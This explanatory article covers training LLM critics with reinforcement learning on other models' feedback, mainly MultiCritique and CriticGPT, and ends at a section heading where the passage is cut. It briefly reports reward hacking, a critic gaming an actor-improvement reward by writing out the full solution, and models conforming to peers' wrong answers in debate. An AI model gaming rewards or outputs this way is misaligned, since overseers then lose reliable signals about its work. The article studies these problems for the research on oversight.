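# Training language models to critique outputs with reinforcement learning on feedback from other models

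## What does it mean to train a critic on other models' feedback?

A critic is a language model that reads another model's output and explains what is wrong with it and how to fix it. Early critics learned from critiques and ratings from people. Many newer ones learn from signals from other language models, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

A model is given an arithmetic word problem in which a shop has 3 boxes of 24 pencils, sells 15 pencils, and shares the rest equally among 3 classrooms. It has to find how many pencils each classroom gets. The model computes 24 − 15 = 9, then 3 × 9 = 27, then 27 ÷ 3 = 9, and answers 9. A useful critique would point out that the first step removes 15 pencils from every box, although the shop sold 15 in all, and would suggest working out the total before subtracting. Given that critique, the model computes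 72 − 15 = 57 and 57 ÷ 3 = 19, which is correct.

The model that solves the problem is the actor. Its second attempt is the revision, which many papers call a refinement. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that a critic needs. Discriminability is how accurately the critic tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. Helpfulness is how much its critique improves the revision. A critic can easily have one ability without the other. For example, a critic that writes only "this is wrong" under every wrong answer has good discriminability but may not help at all.

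A bad critique can also lead the actor to abandon a correct answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) track $p_{cc}$, the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and $p_{cw}$, the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If the actor starts with accuracy $p$, its accuracy after one revision is $p\,p_{cc} + (1-p)\,p_{cw}$. Suppose an actor is right 60% of the time and the critic leads it to fix 30% of its errors. If the critic also spoils 10% of the correct answers, accuracy rises to 66%. If it spoils 20%, accuracy stays at 60%.

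### Why researchers want critics

One reason to train a critic is to help people oversee other models. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which works only while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that if raters check carelessly, a model can learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. With a critique, the rater has to recognise a flaw rather than find it, which is usually easier, but not always. Saunders and colleagues give the example of proposals for solving climate change, where checking a single objection can raise a hard economic question.

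The other reason is to get better feedback for training. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person typically spends several minutes comparing two answers and produces one bit of information. The actor can learn more from a critique of the pencil solution, which identifies the faulty step and how to fix it.

Whether a critic needs its own training is less settled. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dedicated critics consistently outperform the common practice of using one model both to write and to critique. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) discusses the related case of judges, models that score or compare outputs, and says most projects do not need their own because the leading general models already get extensive training for that job. Both may be right, because several of the survey's examples date from 2023 and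 2024, and general models have improved a lot since.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts. Given thousands of flawed solutions paired with critiques, a model learns to write critiques like those, including whatever mistakes they contain.

The alternative is to let the model write its own critiques and train it to favor the better ones. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same input and a label for the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to give any output a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model can raise the measured reward without doing the intended task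 any better, a failure known as reward hacking. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RLHF, the version that uses human preferences, as "fiddly".

Three algorithms recur in the critic literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares an output's probability under the updated model with its probability under the previous one, and stops pushing once that ratio has moved past a narrow band around 1. It also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward to come. Reinforcement learning calls that network a "critic" too, but it writes no critiques.
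- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples several outputs for the same input and gives each one the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the output's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on preference pairs, with a loss much like that of supervised fine-tuning.

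With GRPO, a critic might write four critiques of the wrong solution to the pencil problem, each earning a reward of 1 if the actor's revision reaches 19 and 0 otherwise. If two succeed, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the successful critiques get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the example. Xie and colleagues chose GRPO after finding PPO unstable, with noisy value-function estimates of critique quality.

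### Human feedback and AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels that people supply in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output to another with the probability that a model does. How much this matters depends on how closely the model's probabilities match people's.

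AI feedback began with critiques in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model critiques and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, then trains on the revisions. A model also picks the better of two answers to supply preference labels.

Replacing human feedback with AI feedback works well on ordinary writing tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained otherwise similar models on each kind of label. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In dialogue meant to test harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model. Readers can judge quality fairly directly in these tasks, so the results don't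 establish that AI feedback works as well for judging whether a critique of a program is accurate.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The central worry about training critics on other models' feedback is that more data averages out noise but not a bias shared by every label.

### The human-labelled starting point

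Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained their critic using only supervised fine-tuning. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Contractors wrote summaries, critiques and revisions, and also judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. "Helpfulness" here means the contractors' judgement, rather than a measured effect on revisions. For summarisation alone, the training set contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 helpfulness judgements.

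To test the critic, the team asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, and gave some of them eight model-written critiques to help. Those contractors found about 50% more flaws. The extra flaws could have been nitpicks that people accepted too readily, so the team also had contractors write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Assisted contractors found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted ones. The share of critiques that the summary's author considered valid was similar, at 71% with help and 73% without.

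The results for revision were weaker. Revisions written from a critique appeared to beat those written without one, but only when the team sampled several critiques and kept the best. Sampling several revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work even better. Some of the apparent gain from critiques can therefore come from extra attempts, and later experiments need to control for this.

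Two years later OpenAI added reinforcement learning. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic of code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were told to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it.

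The planted bugs helped with both comparing critiques and training critics. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the code had no known bug, but agreed much more when they had a reference bug. Critics trained without the planted bugs did far worse, at least in the team's automated evaluation.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. On inserted bugs, critics trained by reinforcement learning missed fewer than plain ChatGPT. By the team's naive extrapolation, matching them through scale alone would have taken roughly 30 times the pre-training compute. The main CriticGPT system combined reinforcement learning with a search over 28 candidate critiques per input, keeping the one that scored best on a mix of reward and length. Without that search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than the production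 ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it had become more cautious and partly because it had received less training. It was still more precise and more comprehensive than a ChatGPT version with similar training.

CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors working without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because its critiques helped determine which answers were reviewed.

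CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. In a separate test on hard competition problems, an early version did not significantly help people tell correct programs from incorrect ones. That test is close to the situation where oversight would most need a critic.

### What human labels cost

The contractors in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique. At that pace, writing as many code critiques as there are in Saunders and colleagues' training set would take about 12,700 hours. Preference labels are quicker to collect, but Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent.

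Researchers sought substitutes for contractors' feedback because of its quality as well as its price. Contractors missed bugs that the models caught, and they disagreed with one another about which critique was better. Hiring more of them would have produced more labels of the same quality. *EnGRICH* (2026), however, still starts from human critiques. It extracts reusable criteria from them and applies those criteria to much more data that has no human critiques.

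### Where the reward comes from instead

Multi-agent feedback is a training signal that several models, or models playing several roles, produce by acting on one another's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the rewards for training whole teams of models into eight families. Most of the feedback used to train critics comes from four sources, and some methods combine them.

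One way to train a critic on other models' feedback is to pool their critiques. Several models critique the same output, and a filtering step keeps only the sound points. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with four models in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*. Their method, MultiCritique, splits each critique into structured entries called critique units, each covering a single flaw.

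A critic can also be rewarded when another model, the actor, uses the critique to improve its own output. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) ties that reward to one particular actor and trains the two in alternation, because one actor may be unable to carry out a critique that another can. The weakness of this reward is that a critic can earn it in full by giving the answer, such as "the answer is 19" in the pencil problem. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports this behavior on tasks an actor can solve in one pass, where the critic can learn to write out the complete solution for the actor to copy.

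A judge can score the critique itself, without needing a revision. EnGRICH trains a dedicated model to produce meta-critiques, which are judgements of whether a critique is accurate.

The last source of feedback is an opponent, a model rewarded when the critic fails. One model might hide errors for another to find, or two models might argue opposite sides before a judge, as in debate. McAleese and colleagues suggested the first arrangement to replace the contractors who planted bugs.

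None of these labels shows whether training uses an answer key, meaning a reference answer, unit test or rule that determines correctness without a model's opinion. Xi and colleagues describe Critique-RL as a multi-agent framework, but they check the actor's attempts against an answer key during training. Xie and colleagues train "without human supervision", but the reward comes from unit tests that accompany the programming problems. Lan and colleagues filter their critiques partly by checking the revisions they lead to, using exact answer matching for mathematics and a reward model's score for everything else.

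With an answer key, a critique that leads the actor to the wrong answer of 9 pencils gets no reward, even if it convinces other models. If the only feedback comes from other models, the reward depends on whether the judge makes the same mistake as the critic. If both misread the problem as saying that 15 pencils were sold from every box, they accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement. The critique that approves the answer 9 is then rewarded, and training makes similar critiques more likely.

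## How can several models' critiques become a training signal?

Many earlier critique models learned from GPT-4's critiques alone and so picked up its errors. MultiCritique instead turns the critiques of four language models into two kinds of training data. GPT-4 merges the four critiques of each output into one, which a smaller model learns to imitate. The separate critiques also supply preference pairs for reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2024 and published it at EMNLP in November 2025.

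### Preparing the answers

The dataset begins with about 10,700 queries from public collections. They cover 123 kinds of task, including roleplay, legal writing, mathematics and code. Eleven models, from Gemma-2B to Qwen-1.5-72B, answered the queries, and a reward model scored the answers. The team generally kept one low-scoring, one medium and one high-scoring answer per query, giving 32,100 query-answer pairs.

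The good answers are useful because their flaws are harder to see. In *CriticEval*, a benchmark for critics by much of the same team (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people classified the errors in model outputs. Subtle errors made up 48% of the errors in high-quality outputs but 9% in low-quality ones. A critic trained only on bad answers would get little practice at finding subtle errors.

Reward models judge mathematics and code poorly, so for those tasks Lan and colleagues instead sorted answers by which model wrote them. They labeled GPT-4o's answers "high-quality" and those from eight smaller open models "low-quality".

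GPT-4 then writes three notes for each query, which every critic will read:

- A task description, because models often misunderstand what the user wants.
- A list of criteria in two tiers. For a query about how to react to finding a corpse in a hotel room, one broad criterion is accuracy, and a specific criterion under it is describing the legal procedures correctly. GPT-4 also marks how important each specific criterion is.
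- A reference answer meant to satisfy all the criteria. Mathematics and code get none, because reference answers made the critiques of those tasks less varied.

In a preliminary test on 1,280 answers, four small models wrote critiques and then revisions, with and without notes that included a reference answer and a task description. The average reward-model score was −0.11 for the original answers, −0.005 for revisions made without any notes, and 0.085 for revisions made with all the notes. Removing the reference answer lowered the score more than removing the task description. The same models wrote both the critiques and the revisions, so part of the gain may come from copying the reference answer rather than from better critiques.

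### Four critics and one format

The critics are GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B, which all did well on CriticEval as of April 2024. Each sentence of the answer (or each line, for code) carries a label, so that a critic can point to it. Each critic lists the flaws it finds as critique units, and every unit has five fields:

- the location of the flaw
- a description of it
- the one criterion it violates
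- its severity, from negligible to severe
- a suggestion for fixing it

One query in the dataset reads "You are a viking conquering enemy lands. Your name is". The answer is a five-sentence speech by a Viking named Bjorn Ironside. One critique unit, which was kept in the final critique, describes the second sentence as lacking historical and cultural depth, categorizes this under "information richness", and rates it moderate. It suggests adding a battle or prophecy that shaped Bjorn's ambitions. That is specific enough for another model to act on, but a user who mainly wanted a name might not consider the lack of depth a flaw.

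Splitting each critique into separate points makes it possible to pool critiques from several models. A critic can be right about one sentence and wrong about the next, and a grader that scored the whole critique would have to keep or discard both points together.

### How GPT-4 grades the units

GPT-4 reads all four critiques side by side and sorts every unit into one of seven categories. This is the meta-critique step. Human annotators defined the categories and gave each one a number:

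| GPT-4's verdict on the unit | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a helpful suggestion | 0 |
| The sentence has no such flaw | 5 |
| Wrong description of the flaw | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion, or one that adds an error | 4 |
| Wrong criterion | 2 |
| Wrong severity | 1 |
| Reasonable suggestion that would not help | 1 |

Lan and colleagues call these numbers severity scores, but "penalty" is a clearer name because they measure faults in the critique rather than flaws in the answer. A critique's total is the sum of its units' penalties, and a lower total means a better critique.

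The table has no penalty for missing a flaw, so a critique that overlooks every problem in an answer totals zero, the same as one that finds them all and describes them perfectly. This gap is serious because missed errors were among the most frequent failures human annotators found in model-written critiques for CriticEval.

GPT-4's verdicts are also noisy. In the CriticEval tests, Lan and colleagues measured how closely models' ratings of critiques correlated with human ratings, with 100 as perfect correlation. GPT-4 scored 66 with a human-checked reference critique and 47 without one. Human raters averaged 79. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 has three other models' critiques to compare with its own but no human-checked one, so its accuracy there is probably closer to the lower score.

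### Merging the critiques

After grading, GPT-4 writes the final critique. It keeps the units it judged correct and combines those that make the same point about the same sentence. It can repair a faulty unit if the corrected point appears nowhere else. It then summarises how the answer does on each broad criterion and scores the answer from 1 to 10, on a scale where the reference answer is around 8.

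The four critics together produce about 15 units per answer, and the merged critique contains 4.08 on average. GPT-4's critiques average 4.02 units, so the merged critique is barely longer. It also covers slightly more of the criteria, 2.84 compared with 2.76 for GPT-4's. If merged critiques are much better than GPT-4's, most of the improvement must come from replacing bad units with good ones.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student model on the 32,100 merged critiques. The student learns to write the three notes before the critique, so the finished critic doesn't need GPT-4 to prepare the notes.

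### Why the critics do not discuss

In Lan and colleagues' system, each critic works alone, and only GPT-4 sees all four critiques. Many multi-agent systems let models read and respond to one another's arguments, but the team decided against this after a preliminary study in which critiques influenced one another and became less diverse. The paper gives no figures for that study, though later experiments on debate support the decision.

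In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues had three copies of the same model answer questions and then revise their answers over several rounds. The copies read each other's responses in the debate condition, while in the control each reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Across three small open models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control. It improved accuracy over a simple majority vote by only about one point in two models and by less in the third.

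The team also forced models to answer before they had written any reasoning of their own. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answer changes that followed debate already appeared in these early answers, compared with 22% of the changes made without peers. Much of the model's later reasoning therefore seems to have justified an answer it had already taken from its peers.

Weaker models seem especially easy to sway. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini overcame an incorrect consensus in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, while the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one mixed team. Adding stronger models doesn't necessarily fix this, since *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

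Discussion isn't always harmful, though. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that models sometimes change their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing peers' answers, so not every change in a debate is conformity. When at least one peer had the correct answer, models adopted correct answers from peers more often than they picked up new errors.

These experiments all tested answers to questions rather than critiques, so they don't settle whether MultiCritique's critics should work separately. But MultiCritique aims to collect as many different valid points as possible, and a discussion might suppress one critic's unusual observation. The disadvantage of working separately is that no critic can defend a point that GPT-4 wrongly rejects.

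The critics are also not fully independent. All four read the same task description, criteria and reference answer, so a mistake by GPT-4 in any of these can affect every critique even if the critics never discuss it. Different models can also make the same mistake independently.

### From graded critiques to preference pairs

The penalties also supply the data for reinforcement learning. Lan and colleagues take two critiques of the same answer and pair them if their total penalties differ by more than 5. The critique with the lower total is the preferred one.

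Because GPT-4's grades are noisy, each pair must then pass a second test based on revisions. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (InternLM2.5, Llama-3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral) each revise the answer eight times using the preferred critique and eight times using the rejected one, giving 32 revisions per critique. A reward model, InternLM2-20B-reward, scores the revisions, and the pair is kept only if the preferred critique's revisions have the higher average score. This filter is called MARS in the preprint and MARV (Multi-Agent-Revision-Validating) in the published version.

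For mathematics, an answer key replaces the reward model. In the pencil problem, the filter would count how many of the 32 revisions arrive at 19. The paper mentions no equivalent for code, such as running unit tests, even though it describes reward models as too inaccurate to sort the original code answers.

To see how the two tests work together, suppose a user asks how to store fresh basil, and a model answers: "Put the basil in the fridge. Trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water. Change the water every two days." The first sentence is bad advice because cold turns basil leaves black.

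Critique A has two units. One explains the problem with the fridge and suggests leaving the glass on the counter. GPT-4 grades this unit as correct, so its penalty is 0. The other points out that the answer never explains why the water needs changing, and rates this flaw "severe". GPT-4 agrees that this is a flaw but not that it is severe, so the penalty is 1, and the total for the critique is also 1.

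Critique B has three units:

- It claims that standing the stems in water will rot them. GPT-4 finds no such flaw, for a penalty of 5.
- It notices that the fridge is a problem but suggests freezing the whole bunch, which is a wrong suggestion, for a penalty of 4.
- It asks for a friendlier tone, which is reasonable but wouldn't improve the answer, for a penalty of 1.

The total is 10. The gap of 9 is large enough to form a pair, with A preferred. If revisions based on A then average 1.1 on the reward model's scale and revisions based on B average 0.4, the pair stays in the dataset. If B's revisions averaged 1.3 instead, perhaps because the reward model gave the friendlier tone a high score and did not account for the advice about freezing, the pair would be dropped.

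Another critique, C, finds nothing wrong and lists no units, so its total is 0. C's total exceeds B's by enough to form a pair, which may be reasonable, since giving no advice can be better than giving bad advice. But the totals for C and A differ by only 1, so they never form a pair. The preference data therefore doesn't show that A is better than C, although A found the one serious error in the answer and C missed it.

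The filter can't fix this because it can only remove pairs, not add them or reverse their preferences. Empty critiques are probably rare, since the four critics average between 3.4 and 4 units per answer, but the same problem arises between an accurate critique that finds one flaw and an equally accurate one that finds four. The student has to learn thoroughness mainly by imitating the merged critiques during supervised fine-tuning.

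### Training the reward model

The filter leaves 19,700 pairs. Lan and colleagues use them to train a second reward model, which scores critiques rather than answers. It starts from InternLM2-7B-Chat and learns by minimising a focal ranking loss:

$$L = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2 \log P, \qquad P = \sigma(r_+ - r_-)$$

Here $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected critiques, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the gap between them into $P$, the probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred critique being better. $-\log P$ is the ordinary ranking loss, and the squared factor in front of it shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

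If the preferred critique scores one point higher than the rejected one, then $P = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the ordinary loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. The factor $(1 - 2 \times 0.23)^2 \approx 0.29$ reduces the loss to about 0.09. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, with $P = 0.4$, then $P - \tfrac12$ is negative, so the maximum is 0, the factor is 1, and the loss stays at $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The loss for the wrongly ranked pair is about ten times the loss for the correctly ranked one, compared with about three times under the ordinary loss.

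The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open models, adapts this loss from a method for detecting objects in images. The InternLM2 team had up to 2.4 million preference pairs, many of them easy, and wanted to keep the reward model from overfitting to the easy ones.

The same property can be a drawback when labels are noisy. If GPT-4 has marked the worse critique as preferred, a good reward model will disagree with the label, and the loss will push hardest on that pair. This may be one reason removing the revision filter hurt the trained critic in Lan and colleagues' ablation.

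PPO then trains the critic against the new reward model. The four original critics and the four revising models are not used in this stage, so the multi-agent feedback reaches the critic being trained only through the single score the reward model gives each critique.

This leaves room for reward hacking. The InternLM2 team found that later stages of PPO tended to expose shortcuts in its reward model. It updated the model over three rounds of training, and 20 to 100 new preference pairs were usually enough to fix a shortcut. Lan and colleagues describe training their reward model once, before PPO begins.

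### What the data cost

Building the dataset cost $9,180 in fees for OpenAI's models and $125.60 for Claude, or about $0.29 for each of the 32,100 samples. Lan and colleagues compare this with $8 for a human-written critique, about 28 times as much.

The $0.29 covers only those fees, not the computing needed to run the open models, which wrote most of the original answers, half of the critiques and all of the revisions. At 64 revisions per pair, the 19,700 pairs that passed the filter required about 1.3 million revisions, and the pairs it dropped needed revisions too.

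People also contributed more than the paper's phrase "without any human annotation" suggests. Annotators defined the seven categories and their penalties. The model that scores the revisions probably reflects some human judgement too, because the InternLM2 team reports using professional annotators' preferences to improve its reward models.

### How much rests on single models

About 99% of the fees went to OpenAI, which reflects how much of the pipeline GPT-4 runs. It writes the task description, the criteria and the reference answer. It is one of the four critics, and it also grades every critic's units, including its own. It writes the merged critique and the final score too, so it determines which of the other three critics' points are kept.

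Suppose that, in the basil example, GPT-4 wrongly judges that basil belongs in the fridge. It will probably grade critique A's best unit as describing a flaw that doesn't exist, which raises A's total from 1 to 6. Critique C, which points out no flaws, still has a total of 0, so the gap is now large enough to form a pair, with C as the preferred critique.

The revision filter might catch this. Revisions based on critique A move the basil to the counter, and if the reward model scores them as an improvement, the filter removes the pair. If the reward model also favours keeping basil in the fridge, the pair stays. Because both models then make the same mistake, the critic learns to miss the error rather than report it.

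Lan and colleagues tested whether the pipeline depends on GPT-4 by having Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B repeat the grading and merging on 200 samples. The two models agreed with GPT-4 on whether a unit was correct 71% and 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their overall scores for the answers correlated with GPT-4's at 0.58 and 0.60. The paper concludes that other advanced models could replace GPT-4 in the pipeline.

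They could run the pipeline, but the data would be quite different. At 71% agreement, nearly three in ten units get the opposite verdict. If the disagreements were independent, two graders would agree on every unit of a typical four-unit critique only about a quarter of the time. Agreement with GPT-4 also doesn't show which model is right when they differ.

In a separate check, three human annotators rated the severity of flaws in 200 samples and agreed with the pipeline's ratings 77% of the time, against 25% by chance. This supports the severity field of the critique unit, but it gives little evidence on whether GPT-4 is right to accept or reject a unit, which matters much more for the training data.

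Using GPT-4 as both critic and grader may add a further bias. Batra and colleagues found that the same text influenced a model differently depending on whether the prompt attributed it to that model or to another one. Their experiments used much smaller models, and GPT-4 could favour points that match its own reasoning even without being told which units are its own.

The revision stage also depends on a single model, because InternLM2-20B-reward alone determines which revisions are better, except in mathematics. Four other models write the revisions, which reduces the risk that a critique looks good only because one of them happens to handle it well. The reward model was the top model on a leading benchmark for reward models when the project began, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may vary between tasks. If it tends to score longer, more detailed answers higher, critiques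 like the one calling for more Viking history will pass the filter whether or not users want the extra detail.

The same reward model also sorted most of the original answers into quality levels and scored the preliminary test of GPT-4's notes. It belongs to the InternLM family, as do one of the four critics, one of the four revising models, the main student model, and the reward model used to train that student.

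## How much did feedback from several models improve critiques?

MultiCritique greatly improved a weak 7-billion-parameter model, but most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's critiques alone would have produced much of that gain, and pooling critiques from four models added a little more. Reinforcement learning raised some scores and left others unchanged.

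### What the two benchmarks measure

Lan and colleagues tested their critics on CriticEval, their own benchmark, and on CriticBench, which comes from another team. CriticEval covers nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, chat, mathematics and coding. The MultiCritique results use four scores from it:

- Score correlation: the critic gives each answer a numerical score, and the benchmark compares the resulting ranking with a ranking by human scores. Perfect agreement is 100, and no relationship is 0.
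- Critique grade: GPT-4 grades the text of the critique from 1 to 10. It sees a human-checked reference critique, which counts as an 8.
- Revision pass rate: five models revise answers to mathematics and programming problems using the critique, and an answer key decides what share of the revisions are correct.
- Revision grade: Llama-3.1-70B revises answers to the other tasks, and GPT-4 grades the revisions from 1 to 10.

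The first score mostly reflects discriminability, and the two revision scores reflect helpfulness. The critique grade is GPT-4's rating of a critique's quality, which may not match how useful the critique is to an actor.

CriticBench is simpler. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, collected about 3,800 model answers to problems in mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning, algorithms and code. The critic has to say whether each answer is right or wrong. Its F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, with recall $R$, the share of wrong answers that it flags:

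$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Nearly 52% of the answers in CriticBench are wrong, so a critic that flagged every answer would have a precision of about 0.52 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 68 on a 100-point scale. Random guessing scores 50.8. A careful critic that flagged 30 of every 100 answers, 24 of them correctly, would have a precision of 0.80 but a recall of about 0.46, for an F1 of about 59.

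### The results for InternLM2-7B

| Score | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score correlation | 38.78 | 58.15 | 63.28 | 76.09 |
| Critique grade | 3.73 | 5.71 | 6.07 | 7.90 |
| Revision pass rate (%) | 14.48 | 19.33 | 19.26 | 26.88 |
| Revision grade | 3.32 | 5.78 | 6.33 | 7.71 |
| CriticBench F1 | 24.71 | 75.15 | 75.66 | 78.75 |

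Lan and colleagues report "absolute" improvements in the critique grade of 19.8% from supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% from reinforcement learning, but the two figures use different bases. Supervised fine-tuning raised the grade by 1.98 points on a ten-point scale, or 19.8% of the scale. Reinforcement learning raised it by 0.36 points, which is a relative improvement of 6.3% over the supervised model's grade of 5.71, or 3.6% of the scale. Supervised fine-tuning therefore produced about 85% of the total rise in the critique grade. It also produced 99% of the rise in F1.

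The starting point was also unusually low. The team began with a version of InternLM2-7B from before its developers' own reinforcement learning. That version's critique grade was 3.73, while the finished chat version got 5.20 in the original CriticEval tests by Lan and colleagues. The two tests may use different parts of the benchmark, but GPT-4's critique grade is almost the same in both (7.84 and 7.90), so the comparison is probably fair. A developer starting from the finished model would have had much less to gain.

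The initial F1 of 24.71 is well below what random guessing would score. A model usually scores this low because it approves nearly every answer. For example, Lin and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a small model, flagged only 4.8% of answers under one prompt and had an F1 of 11.84. Much of the rise to 75.15 could therefore come from InternLM2-7B learning to flag answers at all. The final score is only about 7 points above what a critic would get by flagging every answer. The rise in score correlation is better evidence that the model learned to tell good answers from bad ones, because a critic can't raise it by being harsher on every answer.

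Reinforcement learning's 5-point gain in score correlation is less secure. The main results give 58.15 for supervised fine-tuning alone, but an appendix comparing training recipes gives 63.85 for what should be the same model, trained with the recipe that Lan and colleagues chose for all their experiments. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, reinforcement learning didn't improve the correlation. A large gain would be slightly surprising anyway, because according to the preprint, the preference pairs covered only the critique units and not the critic's overall score for an answer, so any improvement in scoring had to be indirect.

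### Four teachers or one?

To test the effect of pooling the teachers' critiques, the team trained the same model on each teacher's critiques separately. They otherwise prepared the data in nearly the same way, and every version also learned from GPT-4's notes on the task, criteria and reference answer.

| Score | All four, pooled | GPT-4 only | Claude-1-instant only | Qwen-1.5-72B only | InternLM2-20B only |
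|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score correlation | 59.74 | 58.53 | 56.77 | 57.30 | 54.73 |
| Critique grade | 5.17 | 5.07 | 5.01 | 4.89 | 4.84 |
| Revision pass rate (%) | 20.92 | 18.39 | 19.00 | 17.74 | 17.52 |
| Revision grade | 6.05 | 5.87 | 5.79 | 5.81 | 5.82 |

Pooling critiques from several models gave the best result on all four scores, but its lead in the critique grade was small. Pooled critiques raised the grade by 1.44 points from the untrained model's 3.73, while GPT-4's critiques alone raised it by 1.34. Even InternLM2-20B's critiques raised it by 1.11.

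These versions have lower critique grades than the main model because the team left the closing summary and overall score out of 95% of the training data. The other 5% was complete pooled samples, which every version needed to learn to score answers. The single-teacher versions were therefore also trained on a few pooled critiques, so the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of pooling.

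The revision pass rate is better evidence for pooling. It rose by 6.4 points with pooled critiques and by 3.9 with GPT-4's, and GPT-4 does not grade it. But factors other than pooling also affect this score. The main supervised model learned from pooled critiques that included summaries, and its pass rate was 1.6 points lower, at 19.33. Lan and colleagues average their results over three runs but give no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much of pooling's 2.5-point lead over GPT-4's critiques is noise.

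GPT-4's notes seem to have mattered more than pooling feedback from several models. When the team removed all the notes from training, the critique grade fell from 5.71 to 5.12 and the pass rate fell from 19.33 to 13.86, below the untrained model's. Not every note improved every measure. Without the criteria, the revision grade rose from 5.78 to 6.17. Removing only the reference answers cut the pass rate to 16.42, which is odd because the mathematics and coding samples never had reference answers.

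The team also trained InternLM2-7B on three older datasets of GPT-4 critiques. The best of them, UltraFeedback, gave a critique grade of 4.42, far below MultiCritique's 5.71. This gap is a good reason to prefer the MultiCritique dataset, but it is weak evidence about the effect of pooling several models' feedback, because the datasets also differ in their queries, answers, notes and format. Training on GPT-4's critiques alone, in MultiCritique's format, gave 5.07.

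### What the revision filter added

The largest measured benefit of using several models came from the filter on the preference pairs, which keeps a pair only if four other models write better revisions from the preferred critique. Reinforcement learning raised the critique grade from 5.71 to 6.07 with the filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without it. GPT-4's unfiltered preferences were apparently too noisy to train on.

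The unfiltered critic's revision grade was 5.99, still above the supervised model's 5.78, and its score correlation was 63.05, almost the same as with the filter. Its pass rate was slightly lower, at 18.79. Lan and colleagues conclude that the filter stabilises reinforcement learning, which is plausible, though an unlucky PPO run could also cause a drop in one score. The experiment supports checking critiques against revisions, but it doesn't show that four revisers are better than one, because it didn't include a filter with a single reviser.

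### Scores that fell

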